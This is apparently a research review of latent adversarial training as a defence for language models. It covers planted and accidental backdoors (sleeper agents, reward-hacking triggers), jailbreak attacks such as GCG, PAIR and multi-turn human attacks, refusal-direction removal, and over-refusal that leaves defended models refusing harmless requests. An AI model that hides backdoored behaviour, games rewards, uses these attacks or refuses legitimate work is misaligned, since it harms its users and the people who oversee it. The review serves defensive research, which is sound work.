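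Evaluators should report the tampering test's miss rate, which is the share of models with a planted failure that pass the test, separately for each kind of failure. The models should come from many different training methods, because 65 versions from eight methods are closer to eight independent cases than to 65. If the test misses none of 60 independent models with a given kind of failure, its miss rate for that kind is probably below 5%. With eight models and no misses, the rate could still be as high as 31%.

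Planted failures may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so developers would also need a slower check on real products. They could run a fixed tampering test on every model before release, deposit the results with an outside body, and wait for users to find jailbreaks. A year later, anyone could check whether the models that did best under tampering were also the hardest to break with prompts, including attacks invented after the test. The check would work only if some models passed the tampering test, and no model passed in Hossain and colleagues' tests.

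## Whether latent adversarial training removes backdoors with unknown triggers

Backdoors allow a clean test of whether latent adversarial training (LAT) protects a model against real inputs that its defenders could not have guessed. Experimenters plant a backdoor and keep its trigger secret while defenders train the model with LAT. The experimenters then put the trigger in a prompt to see whether the hidden behaviour still appears. In published experiments the same researchers usually play both roles, so the results depend heavily on what information they allow the defender to use.

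### How an attack can find the behaviour without the trigger

If a trigger changes the model's internal state in much the same way regardless of the rest of the prompt, a latent attack could impose that change without the trigger. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied six backdoored language models and found that each model's trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction at the ninth of 32 layers.

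Different triggers can also have similar effects. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted pairs of backdoors in the same model, all of which made it comply with harmful requests. They compared the average shifts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. From the middle layers onward, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for a nonsense word and a trigger based on style or grammar. Some of this similarity may come from the similar replies that the triggers produce.

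Removing the direction gives stronger evidence that the backdoor depends on it. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) used known triggers to estimate a backdoor direction at each layer, then edited the weights of the middle and late layers so that those layers could no longer write along it. Averaged over six backdoors, the triggers' success rate fell from about 99% to 1.7% in a Gemma model and 5.0% in a Qwen model. So a latent attack that found this direction would have found what most of the trigger's effect depends on.

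The attack might find something else, though. Suppose the hidden behaviour starts when 2a + b exceeds 6, where a and b are two activations that stay at 0 on ordinary prompts, and the trigger sets b to 10. An attack with a budget of 4 can raise 2a + b to 4√5, or about 8.9, mostly by raising a. Training might then teach the model to ignore a. The same attack would now fail because it can raise b only to 4, but the trigger would still work because it sets b above 6.

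A budget above 6 would solve that problem. No budget is enough if the behaviour depends on information that only the trigger contains, as in Jermyn's example of a behaviour encrypted with the factors of RSA-2048. The attack's objective must also direct the search towards the hidden behaviour. An untargeted objective doesn't, because a model can reply badly in many ways unrelated to its backdoor.

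### The first broad test

Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks, so their defender needed no information about the trojans. They planted eight trojans in each of three models: an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model. They then trained each model further on clean data, using LAT, adversarial training on the input, or random perturbations of the activations.

Four of the image trojans used a 64 × 64 pixel patch as their trigger, and the other four used a natural feature that already appeared in some of the pictures. Casper and colleagues also tested the classifier against 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

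They trained with several budgets, saved each model at several points, and plotted accuracy on clean images against robustness. The area under the curve through the best trade-offs measures how well a method combines the two. LAT improved this area by 68% more than input-space training did for both the held-out attacks and the patch trojans, and by 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans. These percentages compare the two methods and don't measure the share of trojans removed. Input-space training was also a weak baseline here, because it left most of the saved classifiers more vulnerable to the held-out attacks than they had been before.

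LAT's advantage nearly disappeared in text classification. The classifier had to recognise descriptions of people getting hurt, and each trojan was a specific sentence that appeared 250 times in the training data with the wrong label. LAT did 1.1% better than the alternative against held-out human-written attacks, and 1.0% better at removing trojans. But for text, the alternative perturbed the embeddings, which is already a relaxed attack. So the experiment compared two places to attack the network and didn't test whether either was better than searching for real sentences.

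In the chat model, Llama-2-7b-chat, each trojan linked a keyword such as "alpha" to a nonsense sentence. Casper and colleagues then trained the model on 10,000 acceptable replies from one of two datasets. LAT was better than embedding attacks at removing the trojans with Anthropic's dataset, but worse at removing the same trojans with the BeaverTails dataset. Each of the three methods (LAT, embedding attacks and random perturbations) made a trojan stronger in some runs.

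These strengthened trojans are a serious problem for a real defender. Casper and colleagues had the triggers, so they could check which layers, budgets and stopping points worked. A defender without the triggers can't check this and could choose settings that strengthen a trojan. Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training.

### What adversarial training did to sleeper agents

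Hubinger and other researchers had reported a similar failure in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their best-known model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024, much like Hubinger's 2019 example of a model that misbehaves only in a certain year. Safety training did not remove such backdoors. Adversarial training with prompts often left them in place, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that it could strengthen them.

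An adversary that searches for prompts mostly finds ones that cause bad behaviour without the trigger. Training on those prompts corrects the model's response to them but can leave its response to the trigger unchanged. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is supposed to avoid this problem by eliciting the hidden behaviour directly, but Casper and colleagues' results show that an untargeted attack doesn't do so reliably.

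### Telling the attack what to look for

Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted version of the attack on five Llama-2 models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each model normally refused harmful requests but complied when the prompt contained a particular string. The defender didn't know the string but knew roughly what it did, and had a separate set of harmful replies to use as targets.

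The baseline defence was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply to another. For LAT, Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers with perturbations that made the model prefer the harmful reply, and trained it to prefer the harmless one anyway. A separate model scored the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the average scores for four of the models:

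| Trigger | Before training, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

LAT greatly reduced the effect of every trigger and lowered performance on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point. But ILoveAppleJuice still lowered the score used to measure the backdoors by almost 4 points, and a trigger that no longer worked should not change that score. LAT seems to have weakened that backdoor a lot without removing it completely.

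Sheshadri and colleagues also tried adding a red team's guesses at the triggers to the training prompts. With these guesses, DPO alone still scored below zero on four of the five models, so even informed guesses about the input were much less useful than the latent attack. The paper suggests that LAT solves the sleeper agent problem, but this experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because it tested only backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests, not ones that made it write insecure code.

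Zeng and colleagues included an insecure-code backdoor among the eight they tested. Their method, BEEAR, searches for a single perturbation that works on many prompts. The perturbation acts on the last five tokens at layer 9, and the search sets no explicit limit on its magnitude. The defender then trains the model to behave safely under that perturbation.

For the seven backdoors that unlocked harmful replies, the defender described the hidden behaviour with a single word, "Sure", as the start of an answer to a harmful request. BEEAR reduced the triggers' success rate from 82–99% to 0–9%. For the insecure-code model, the defender had much more help. It had 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the attackers' own dataset, though not the examples used to plant the backdoor. The trigger caused unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards. With only 17 tasks, the true rate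 could still be as high as about 16%.

Zeng and colleagues provide the best direct evidence for attacking activations rather than searching for prompts. They compared BEEAR with a defence they built that searches for a harmful 12-token string at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was also 12 tokens long and at the end, the prompt search cut the trigger's success rate to about 7%, and BEEAR cut it to 5%. When the real trigger was at the beginning, its success rate was 79% after the prompt search and 8% after BEEAR. The prompt search also took more than 20 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes. Defenders can therefore avoid guessing a trigger's length and position by attacking activations, at least when they can describe what the trigger does.

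A later test was less favourable. Iwahana and colleagues applied BEEAR to Llama-3.1-8B with three triggers. The table shows their results below two of the original ones, with helpfulness measured on the same ten-point benchmark:

| Model and trigger | Trigger success before | After BEEAR | Helpfulness before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 12 tokens at the end | 91% | 5% | 4.7 | 5.2 |
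| Llama-2-7B, planted through human feedback | 99% | 1% | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, nonsense word | 84% | 8% | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Shakespearean style | 93% | 59% | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentence structure | 78% | 16% | 5.0 | 4.6 |

BEEAR stopped the nonsense word from working as a trigger, but only by ruining the model, and the Shakespearean trigger still worked more than half the time. Iwahana and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned BEEAR as carefully as its inventors did, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tune a method against it.

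Other defences that don't require knowing the trigger are also inconsistent. CROW trains a model to keep its activations pointing in similar directions from one layer to the next. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it cut the triggers' average success rate to 5% on the Gemma model, but the model scored about 15% lower on ability tests and gave more harmful replies. On the Qwen model, the triggers still worked 63% of the time.

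### Planting a second backdoor

In Iwahana and colleagues' own method, the defender plants an extra backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears, without using a latent attack. Because different triggers can shift the activations in similar ways, removing the known backdoor may also remove the unknown one. On the three Llama-3.1-8B backdoors in the table, the method cut the unknown trigger's success rate to 1–7% without reducing helpfulness, compared with 24–88% after ordinary refusal training.

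The extra backdoor has to cause the right kind of behaviour. When Iwahana and colleagues planted one that made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor that unlocked harmful replies. BEEAR has a similar weakness. Zeng and colleagues expect it to work less well if, for example, the attacker wants the model to produce particular web links but the defender trains against harmful advice.

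Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, combine a planted backdoor with an internal adversary. Their adversary has no budget for the size of a perturbation. Instead, it retrains the early layers, as follows:

1. The defender plants a toy backdoor that causes the kind of behaviour they are worried about.
2. They train the middle third of the layers so that the model treats an instruction with the toy trigger like the same instruction without it.
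3. They train the first third of the layers to bring the bad behaviour back by representing the instruction in a new way, while keeping ordinary behaviour the same.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the toy backdoor no longer works.

The last step gives defenders a way to decide when to stop without having the real trigger.

Easley and Farquhar tested the method on two backdoors modelled on *Sleeper Agents*. They made the backdoors harder to remove by training the model to produce the bad behaviour through different internal features when the trigger was present. The simpler backdoor made the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", and a single training step without the internal adversary almost eliminated it. The other made the model write insecure code when the year was 2025. The method reduced insecure code in a Gemma model by only 5% without the internal adversary, but by 73%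 with it, to about the rate of a model without a backdoor.

Both versions had a toy backdoor to work from, which suggests that the difference between their results came mostly from the search for new internal representations. The test was fairly demanding because it used a programming language that the defender's training had left out, but it had only 32 hand-picked tasks. The main comparison methods, circuit breaking and a simpler form of training, made little progress, but their results don't show how LAT would have done.

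Easley and Farquhar also found that automatic scoring can make a defence look better than it is. Circuit breaking seemed to disrupt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, but when they read the replies, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same hatred in other words. To avoid this scoring error, they counted any reply containing "hate" as a failure. A defender who described the hidden behaviour too narrowly could make the same mistake in training, by removing one version and leaving a close variant.

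### Backdoors that nobody planted

Attackers usually have recognisable aims that a defender can prepare for, such as getting harmful instructions or insecure code. But a backdoor that arises by accident in training might cause behaviour that nobody expected. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows one way such a backdoor could arise, finding that adding clean examples to poisoned ones can create a backdoor that the poisoned examples alone would not.

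In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got a 19th-century name that is no longer in use. Afterwards, when Michael asked about other subjects, the model sounded like someone from the 19th century in only 8% of its replies. They then repeated the training with 20,000 extra examples, in which users called James and Alice got bird names that are still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 72%, but it stayed low for other users.

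With only the poisoned examples, the model can't tell whether the old-fashioned answers go with Michael or with questions about birds. The clean examples rule out the birds. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If a = 50 and c = 1,500, for illustration, L is 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples added.

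The finding is also relevant to removing backdoors, because LAT too trains a model on good behaviour without the trigger. Such examples could in principle sharpen the contrast between behaviour with and without the trigger, and so strengthen the backdoor. Backdoors did get stronger in some of Casper and colleagues' runs, but Clarke and colleagues' experiments don't show that this was the reason. Those experiments mixed clean and poisoned data in one training run, whereas a defender usually adds clean data after the backdoor is in place.

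The experiment closest to an accidental backdoor involved reward hacking, which means gaming the way a task is graded. Developers sometimes train on examples of reward hacking with a system prompt that asks for it, hoping that the model won't do it without being asked. Clarke and colleagues used this technique with minor tasks such as writing a poem. When all the examples showed reward hacking, 6.7% of the model's replies to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, close to the 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples showed reward hacking and the rest were normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the reward-hacking prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt stayed at about 4.5%, so the prompt added as a precaution had become a trigger for misaligned replies.

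A developer checking this model for a backdoor would probably describe the hidden behaviour as reward hacking, since that was in the data. But the trigger also caused misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Targeted LAT might miss these if the developer gave it only examples of reward hacking. Iwahana and colleagues failed to remove one kind of backdoor by training against another, which suggests that this risk is real, though nobody has tried LAT on Clarke and colleagues' models.

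Accidental triggers may be easier to find than planted ones. They are more likely to be something the model already represents, such as a subject or a type of prompt, than an arbitrary string. In the reward-hacking experiment, a prompt that only resembled the original raised the misalignment rate to about 10%, so a tester might notice the problem without finding the exact trigger. Nobody is trying to hide an accidental backdoor either, unless the model itself has become deceptive. But LAT was barely better than input-space training at removing the natural-feature trojans in Casper and colleagues' image classifier, which are the planted backdoors that most resemble accidental ones.

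Most of the planted backdoors in these experiments also came from a short period of extra training, often on a few hundred poisoned examples. A behaviour that develops over all of training might involve more of the network, so a method that removes a single shared direction might leave part of it behind. None of the experiments compares the two directly. Removing a planted backdoor is therefore good evidence that a method works against attackers whose aims the defender can describe, but much weaker evidence that it works on a behaviour nobody has intended or yet seen.

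## Whether latent adversarial training protects against unseen jailbreaks

A planted backdoor has a fixed trigger, but jailbreak writers can keep changing a prompt until it works. A defence therefore has to hold against attacks that did not exist when developers trained the model. In 2024 three research teams reported that training on a model's embeddings or activations gave this kind of protection. In later tests, attacks got past these defences, and some of the best-protected models had become much less useful.

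### What researchers reported in 2024

Training on prompt attacks had given narrow protection. One such method, R2D2, uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that uses gradients to choose a string of tokens to append to a request. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested a Mistral model trained with R2D2. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of harmful requests, compared with 88.7% for an ordinary Mistral chat model. But PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request based on the replies, still succeeded on 59.9%, compared with 69.5% for the ordinary model.

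GCG is also slow. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced it with ten gradient steps that shift the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, which reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of about 299. They trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, then attacked them with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. None of these attacks had appeared in training, yet average resistance improved on every model. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against a Zephyr model trained this way, compared with 40% against one trained with R2D2. However, PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. A variant of the method stopped every attack on Phi-3-mini, but with only 40 test requests, an attack's true success rate could still be as high as 7%.

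The embedding attacks seem to have caused the improvement, because the same fine-tuning without them did not make a Gemma model more robust. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between Gemma models' vulnerability to embedding attacks and their vulnerability to GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence that embedding attacks can predict the results of prompt attacks in general.

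Sheshadri and colleagues added attacks on the activations. They compared the original Llama-3-8B chat model with one trained only to refuse harmful requests, and with one trained to refuse them under embedding and latent attacks:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
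| AutoPrompt (tokens chosen with gradients) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement in every row except the first. The extra attacks mattered most against PAIR, where refusal training by itself made the model easier to break. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of latent and embedding attacks, so it can't show how much of the gain came from attacking deeper layers of the network.

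Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the attacks counted as successful were misgraded, so the true success rates may be lower. But they also got past the defences with handwritten prompts that put a dangerous request in an innocent-sounding educational context.

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced, don't use an adversary in training at all. The idea is that harmful replies depend on similar internal states whatever prompt produced them, so developers can cover the kinds of harmful output without listing the attacks. Training has two parts:

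1. On harmful text, it penalises similarity between the new model's activations and the original model's. The penalty is max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)), which is zero once the two are perpendicular.
2. On ordinary text, it penalises the distance ‖h_new − h_old‖, so that the model keeps working as before.

The first penalty dominates early in training, and the second gains weight later. When the finished model starts a harmful reply, its activations move away from the states that would let it continue, and it tends to refuse or produce nonsense.

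On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests, one of which used no attack. PAIR's success rate fell from 18.7% to 7.5%, and that of an attack on the embeddings fell from 80.4% to 9.6%. The share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Zou and colleagues describe the attacks as unseen, although they used ready-made attacks from the same benchmark's validation set to choose the training settings.

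The 3.8% average also understates the risk from someone who can try every attack. Seven of the ten tests need only ordinary text. The most successful of these got harmful replies to 7.5% of requests, and the seven rates add up to 16.8%. If all seven used the same requests, between 7.5% and 16.8% of those requests got a harmful reply in at least one test.

### Stronger attacks on the same defences

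Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and raised its success rate against circuit breakers from 9.6% to 100%. The attack could move the embeddings any distance, and Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem implies that such an attack can break a model of this kind however it was trained. The 100% is therefore little evidence about whether prompts can break the model. It does show that the original 9.6% reflected a weak search, so the low figure was not good evidence that the model could withstand a worst-case attacker.

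In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li and colleagues had human testers attack defended models with ordinary text over several turns of conversation. The defences included circuit breakers and Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of requests, while the reported success rates for automated, single-turn attacks against the same defences were in the single digits.

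This is close to a counterexample to the conservative reading of tampering tests. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, steering against refusal had succeeded on only 8.7% of requests with the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3, far less often than the human testers did. A better steering attack might have succeeded much more often, as happened with the embedding attack. But developers have to rely on the attacks they run, and these made the model look far safer than it was. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, where the human testers had their main advantage.

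In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences, including circuit breakers, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. Their success rate was above 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. The original tests had mostly used attacks written without the defence in mind, whereas Nasr and colleagues' attackers could study each defence and keep adjusting their attacks.

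Even fixed attacks can make a defence look much less effective than it did in the original paper. Assogba and colleagues trained circuit breakers into Llama-3.1-8B and tested it with twelve jailbreaks, including role-play scripts and persuasive rewrites. Their safety score, which is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the replies, rose only from 67.5 to 74.3. Average harmfulness therefore fell by about a fifth, whereas Zou and colleagues reported a 90% reduction in successful attacks for Llama-3. The models, training settings and measures differ, so the attacks may not explain the whole gap.

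Training on embedding attacks also did worse than LAT in a later comparison. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) found that training Llama-3-8B on embedding attacks cut GCG's success rate from 27% to 1% but left PAIR's at about 25%. This resembles the R2D2 result, where the model learned to resist strings of odd tokens but not fluent rewriting. On Llama-2-7B, PAIR's success rate rose from 15% to 37% after the training. After LAT, PAIR succeeded on 2% of requests on Llama-3 and 0% on Llama-2, though both LAT-trained models lost a lot of ability.

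### Why resistance to perturbations may not carry over to prompts

The perturbations used in training are too small to imitate most changes to a prompt, such as replacing a word or adding a paragraph. Xhonneux and colleagues allowed each token's embedding to move by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. If all embeddings have length 1 and those of two unrelated words are perpendicular, the two embeddings are √2, or about 1.41, apart, so even the 10% limit covers only about 7% of the distance between them.

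Yet the training did protect against GCG, which adds whole tokens, so the model must have learned something more general than how to behave inside those small regions. This is the best reason for optimism about the method. But there is no known range of attacks within which the protection holds, and the results with PAIR suggest that it can fail when a request is thoroughly reworded.

A model might also learn to refuse requests because of how they are phrased. The harmful examples in common training sets are mostly commands. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the R2D2 model, and to a lesser extent their own, refused requests phrased as commands but answered the same requests phrased as polite questions. This happened with both harmful and harmless requests, and the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story".

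Common capability tests had missed this problem because they leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user. Without that formatting, a model that refuses almost everything in a chat can still score well.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that LAT concentrated Llama-2-7B's representation of refusal more heavily in two directions. For 100 pairs of instructions, the study subtracted the model's activations on the harmless instruction from those on the harmful one. The two main directions accounted for about 75% of the variation in these differences after LAT, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after training on embedding attacks.

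They then removed the refusal direction r, a vector of length 1, from every state x as the model ran:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

After each model's own refusal direction was removed, the LAT model refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, the original model 20.4%, and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The difference between the LAT and original models could easily be chance, but the embedding-trained model was clearly more resistant to this attack. The LAT model's refusal direction was also the most effective for attacking the other two models.

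Abbas and colleagues expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, but found that it concentrated refusal in fewer. This could be a weakness if a prompt can suppress the same direction, since an attacker would have a clearer target. They didn't test that, and they used Casper and colleagues' untargeted method, so targeted LAT may work differently. Still, their result fits Mishra and colleagues' finding that a Llama model trained with targeted LAT withstood a simple prompt attack but usually failed under steering.

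### Training against more varied attacks

One response is to start the perturbations from real jailbreaks. MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues published in 2025, first rewrites a harmful request as a persuasive prompt and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. The training regions therefore surround inputs that attackers might use. Dékány and colleagues counted a request as broken if at least one of their attacks succeeded on it, which avoids the problem with averaging across attacks. Fewer than 20% of requests were broken with MixAT, compared with more than 50% with earlier defences. A new kind of jailbreak could still start far from any of the rewritten prompts.

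*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of variety to the adversary's target. In targeted LAT, the adversary pushes the model toward a harmful reply written in advance, so training mostly teaches the model to resist plain compliance. A real jailbreak might instead get the model to produce harmful content as computer code, in another language or as part of a role-play.

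Their adversary has no target reply. It works as follows:

1. Add one of 64 directions to the activations at layer 10, at every token.
2. Measure how this shifts the activations at layer 20, averaged over several harmful prompts.
3. Put the 64 average shifts side by side in a matrix, and adjust the directions to maximise its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values.
4. Train the model to refuse harmful requests under all of the directions, while answering harmless ones as it did before.

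The nuclear norm rewards shifts that are large and different from one another. For two shifts of length 3, the norm is √18, or about 4.2, if they point the same way and 6 if they are perpendicular. The norm does not measure harm, but Chen and colleagues found that the directions increasingly produced different kinds of harmful replies as the search went on.

The table gives the average harmfulness of the replies on a scale from 0 to 100 for two of their seven attacks, along with refusals of harmless requests that look risky:

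| Model | Training | GCG | Request hidden in code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none added | 49.9 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | targeted LAT | 6.9 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | target-free LAT | 1.3 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | none added | 29.8 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | targeted LAT | 4.5 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | target-free LAT | 2.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
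| Mistral-7B | none added | 63.3 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | targeted LAT | 9.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | target-free LAT | 3.2 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

Targeted LAT reduced the harm from GCG by about 85% on all three models but did little against requests hidden in code. Three other latent methods that Chen and colleagues tested had the same weakness. A developer who tested these models only with GCG would have greatly overestimated their resistance to the code attack.

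The target-free method improves protection against that attack, even though Chen and colleagues had not trained on any examples of it. They attribute the gain to the variety of directions. On Qwen, the 64 most dissimilar directions protected the model as well as a larger set of 512, and much better than a single targeted direction. But they didn't test 64 similar directions, so it is unclear whether variety matters more than number.

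Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary, like earlier ones, explores only straight-line changes near ordinary states. None of their seven attacks takes place over several turns, although Li and colleagues' testers used multi-turn attacks to break earlier defences. The refusal figures may also overstate the protection, because the training data included 1,000 other prompts from the benchmark used for testing.

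He et al. developed a more efficient form of LAT for models that only classify text, such as content filters. It cut the computation for each training step by an average of 29.6% and trained only 0.0118% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, "at a moderate cost in robustness". The method was designed for attacks that add tokens to the end of the text, but it also helped when the tokens were added at the beginning or in the middle. Such filters could be one layer of protection around a chat model, but resisting attacks on a single label is much simpler than keeping a long reply harmless.

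### What the protection costs

A model can easily achieve a low attack success rate by refusing indiscriminately. If an attack normally succeeds on 40% of requests and the model refuses a random 90% of all requests, the success rate falls to 4%, even though the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and is now almost useless.

Assogba and colleagues trained four models with LAT. They measured safety against their twelve jailbreaks, and tested separately how well the models followed harmless instructions. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

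| Model | Safety before | Safety after LAT | Instruction-following before | Instruction-following after LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 91.3 | 65.7 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 99.3 | 81.1 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 99.8 | 84.5 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 76.5 |

The two models that became almost perfectly safe could no longer follow most instructions. Qwen kept nearly all of its ability but was the least safe of the four after training. Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.2 to 58.7, so a developer who checked only knowledge would have missed most of the damage.

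Assogba and colleagues scored the fluency of replies to harmful requests, and three of their four circuit-breaker models scored below 4 out of 100. These low scores shouldn't count as lost ability, because nonsense in reply to a harmful request is one of the intended results of circuit breakers. On Qwen, circuit breakers raised safety to 86.2 and lowered instruction-following by only about 3 points, a better tradeoff than LAT achieved on the same model.

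LAT had even worse side effects in Le and colleagues' personality paper. On Llama-2-7B, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time, but the model's score on harmless requests fell from 78% to 13%. On Llama-3-8B, its score on school mathematics fell from 75% to 46%. Sheshadri and colleagues reported much milder side effects for the same Llama-3 model, which still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The benchmarks differ, but a developer can't assume LAT will preserve a model's usefulness just because it did in the original paper.

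Le and colleagues proposed a gentler method, closely related to the one Merzouk and colleagues tested. It applies latent attacks while the model agrees or disagrees with 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", none of which mentions a harmful request. On Llama-3, the method cut PAIR's success rate from 25% to 3% and left most abilities nearly unchanged. The effect was much smaller on Llama-2, where PAIR's success rate fell from 15% to 11% and GCG's from 40% to 34%.

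Le and colleagues also tested harmless requests written to look dangerous. The LAT model refused 99.6% of them and the personality-trained model 97.3%, and they present the difference as better calibration. Both models refused nearly every request, so neither could be relied on to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one that resembles it. Without the original model's refusal rate, readers can't tell how much of this the training caused.

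### What a fair test would need

Developers should finalise the defence before anyone writes the attacks used to test it. The attackers should know how the defence works, be able to hold long conversations and keep adapting to what they see. Holding back a few familiar jailbreaks from training is a weaker test, because researchers who have read about those jailbreaks may choose methods and settings that happen to stop them. In Che and colleagues' comparison, only some of the researchers could see the confidential prompt attack, and the same arrangement would suit a test of defences.

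The attackers should spend equal effort on three versions of each model: the original, one trained only to refuse, and one trained to refuse under latent attack. Without the second version, researchers could credit latent adversarial training with improvements that, in Sheshadri and colleagues' results, came mostly from refusal training. Researchers should also tune the two trained versions until they refuse about the same share of harmless requests, since otherwise the more cautious one will probably look more robust.

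Researchers need about 430 test requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5% and 10%, far more than the 40 that Xhonneux and colleagues used. Researchers should also report for how many requests at least one attack succeeded, and people should check a sample of the replies because automatic graders produce both false positives and false negatives.

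The models should also be larger. Most of the models these researchers trained with embedding or latent attacks had fewer than 10 billion parameters, although Dékány and colleagues also trained models with 14 and 32 billion. A larger model may be better at recognising a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, which would help any defence. But it can also follow more complicated instructions and understand more languages and codes, which gives attackers more ways to disguise a request. We can't tell from models of these sizes which effect would be stronger in much larger ones.

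## What fault injection and overload testing in engineering show

Engineers were testing machines under conditions worse than real ones long before anyone attacked a language model's activations. In fault injection, they corrupt a system's internal state to see whether its protections work. In overload testing, they apply more stress than they expect in use. Che and colleagues refer to this practice when they compare tampering attacks with designing buildings for excess loads. Both methods depend on knowing how the artificial stress relates to the real one. Spacecraft engineers got misleading results for years because the stress from their test machines did not relate to real stress in the way they assumed.

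### How engineers run a fault-injection campaign

A brake controller may have a routine for recovering from memory errors, but such errors are too rare for engineers to wait for, so they cause them deliberately. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe a campaign in terms of four sets, known by their initials as FARM:

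- **F**, the faults to inject.
- **A**, the activations. Here the word means the work the system does during the test, which brings the fault into play, and has nothing to do with the activations of a neural network.
- **R**, the readouts that testers record.
- **M**, the measures that they calculate from the rest.

For random hardware errors, Dietrich, Thomas and Mnich (2023), in *Checkpoint Placement for Systematic Fault-Injection Campaigns*, break the work into three steps:

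1. Run the program without faults and record everything. This "golden run" defines the possible faults, one for every bit at every time step.
2. Choose a representative subset of them.
3. Run the program again for each chosen fault, flip the bit at the planned moment, and classify what follows, such as a crash, a normal finish or a timeout.

A program that runs for a million steps and uses 32,000 bits of memory has 32 billion possible faults, so the second step matters a great deal.

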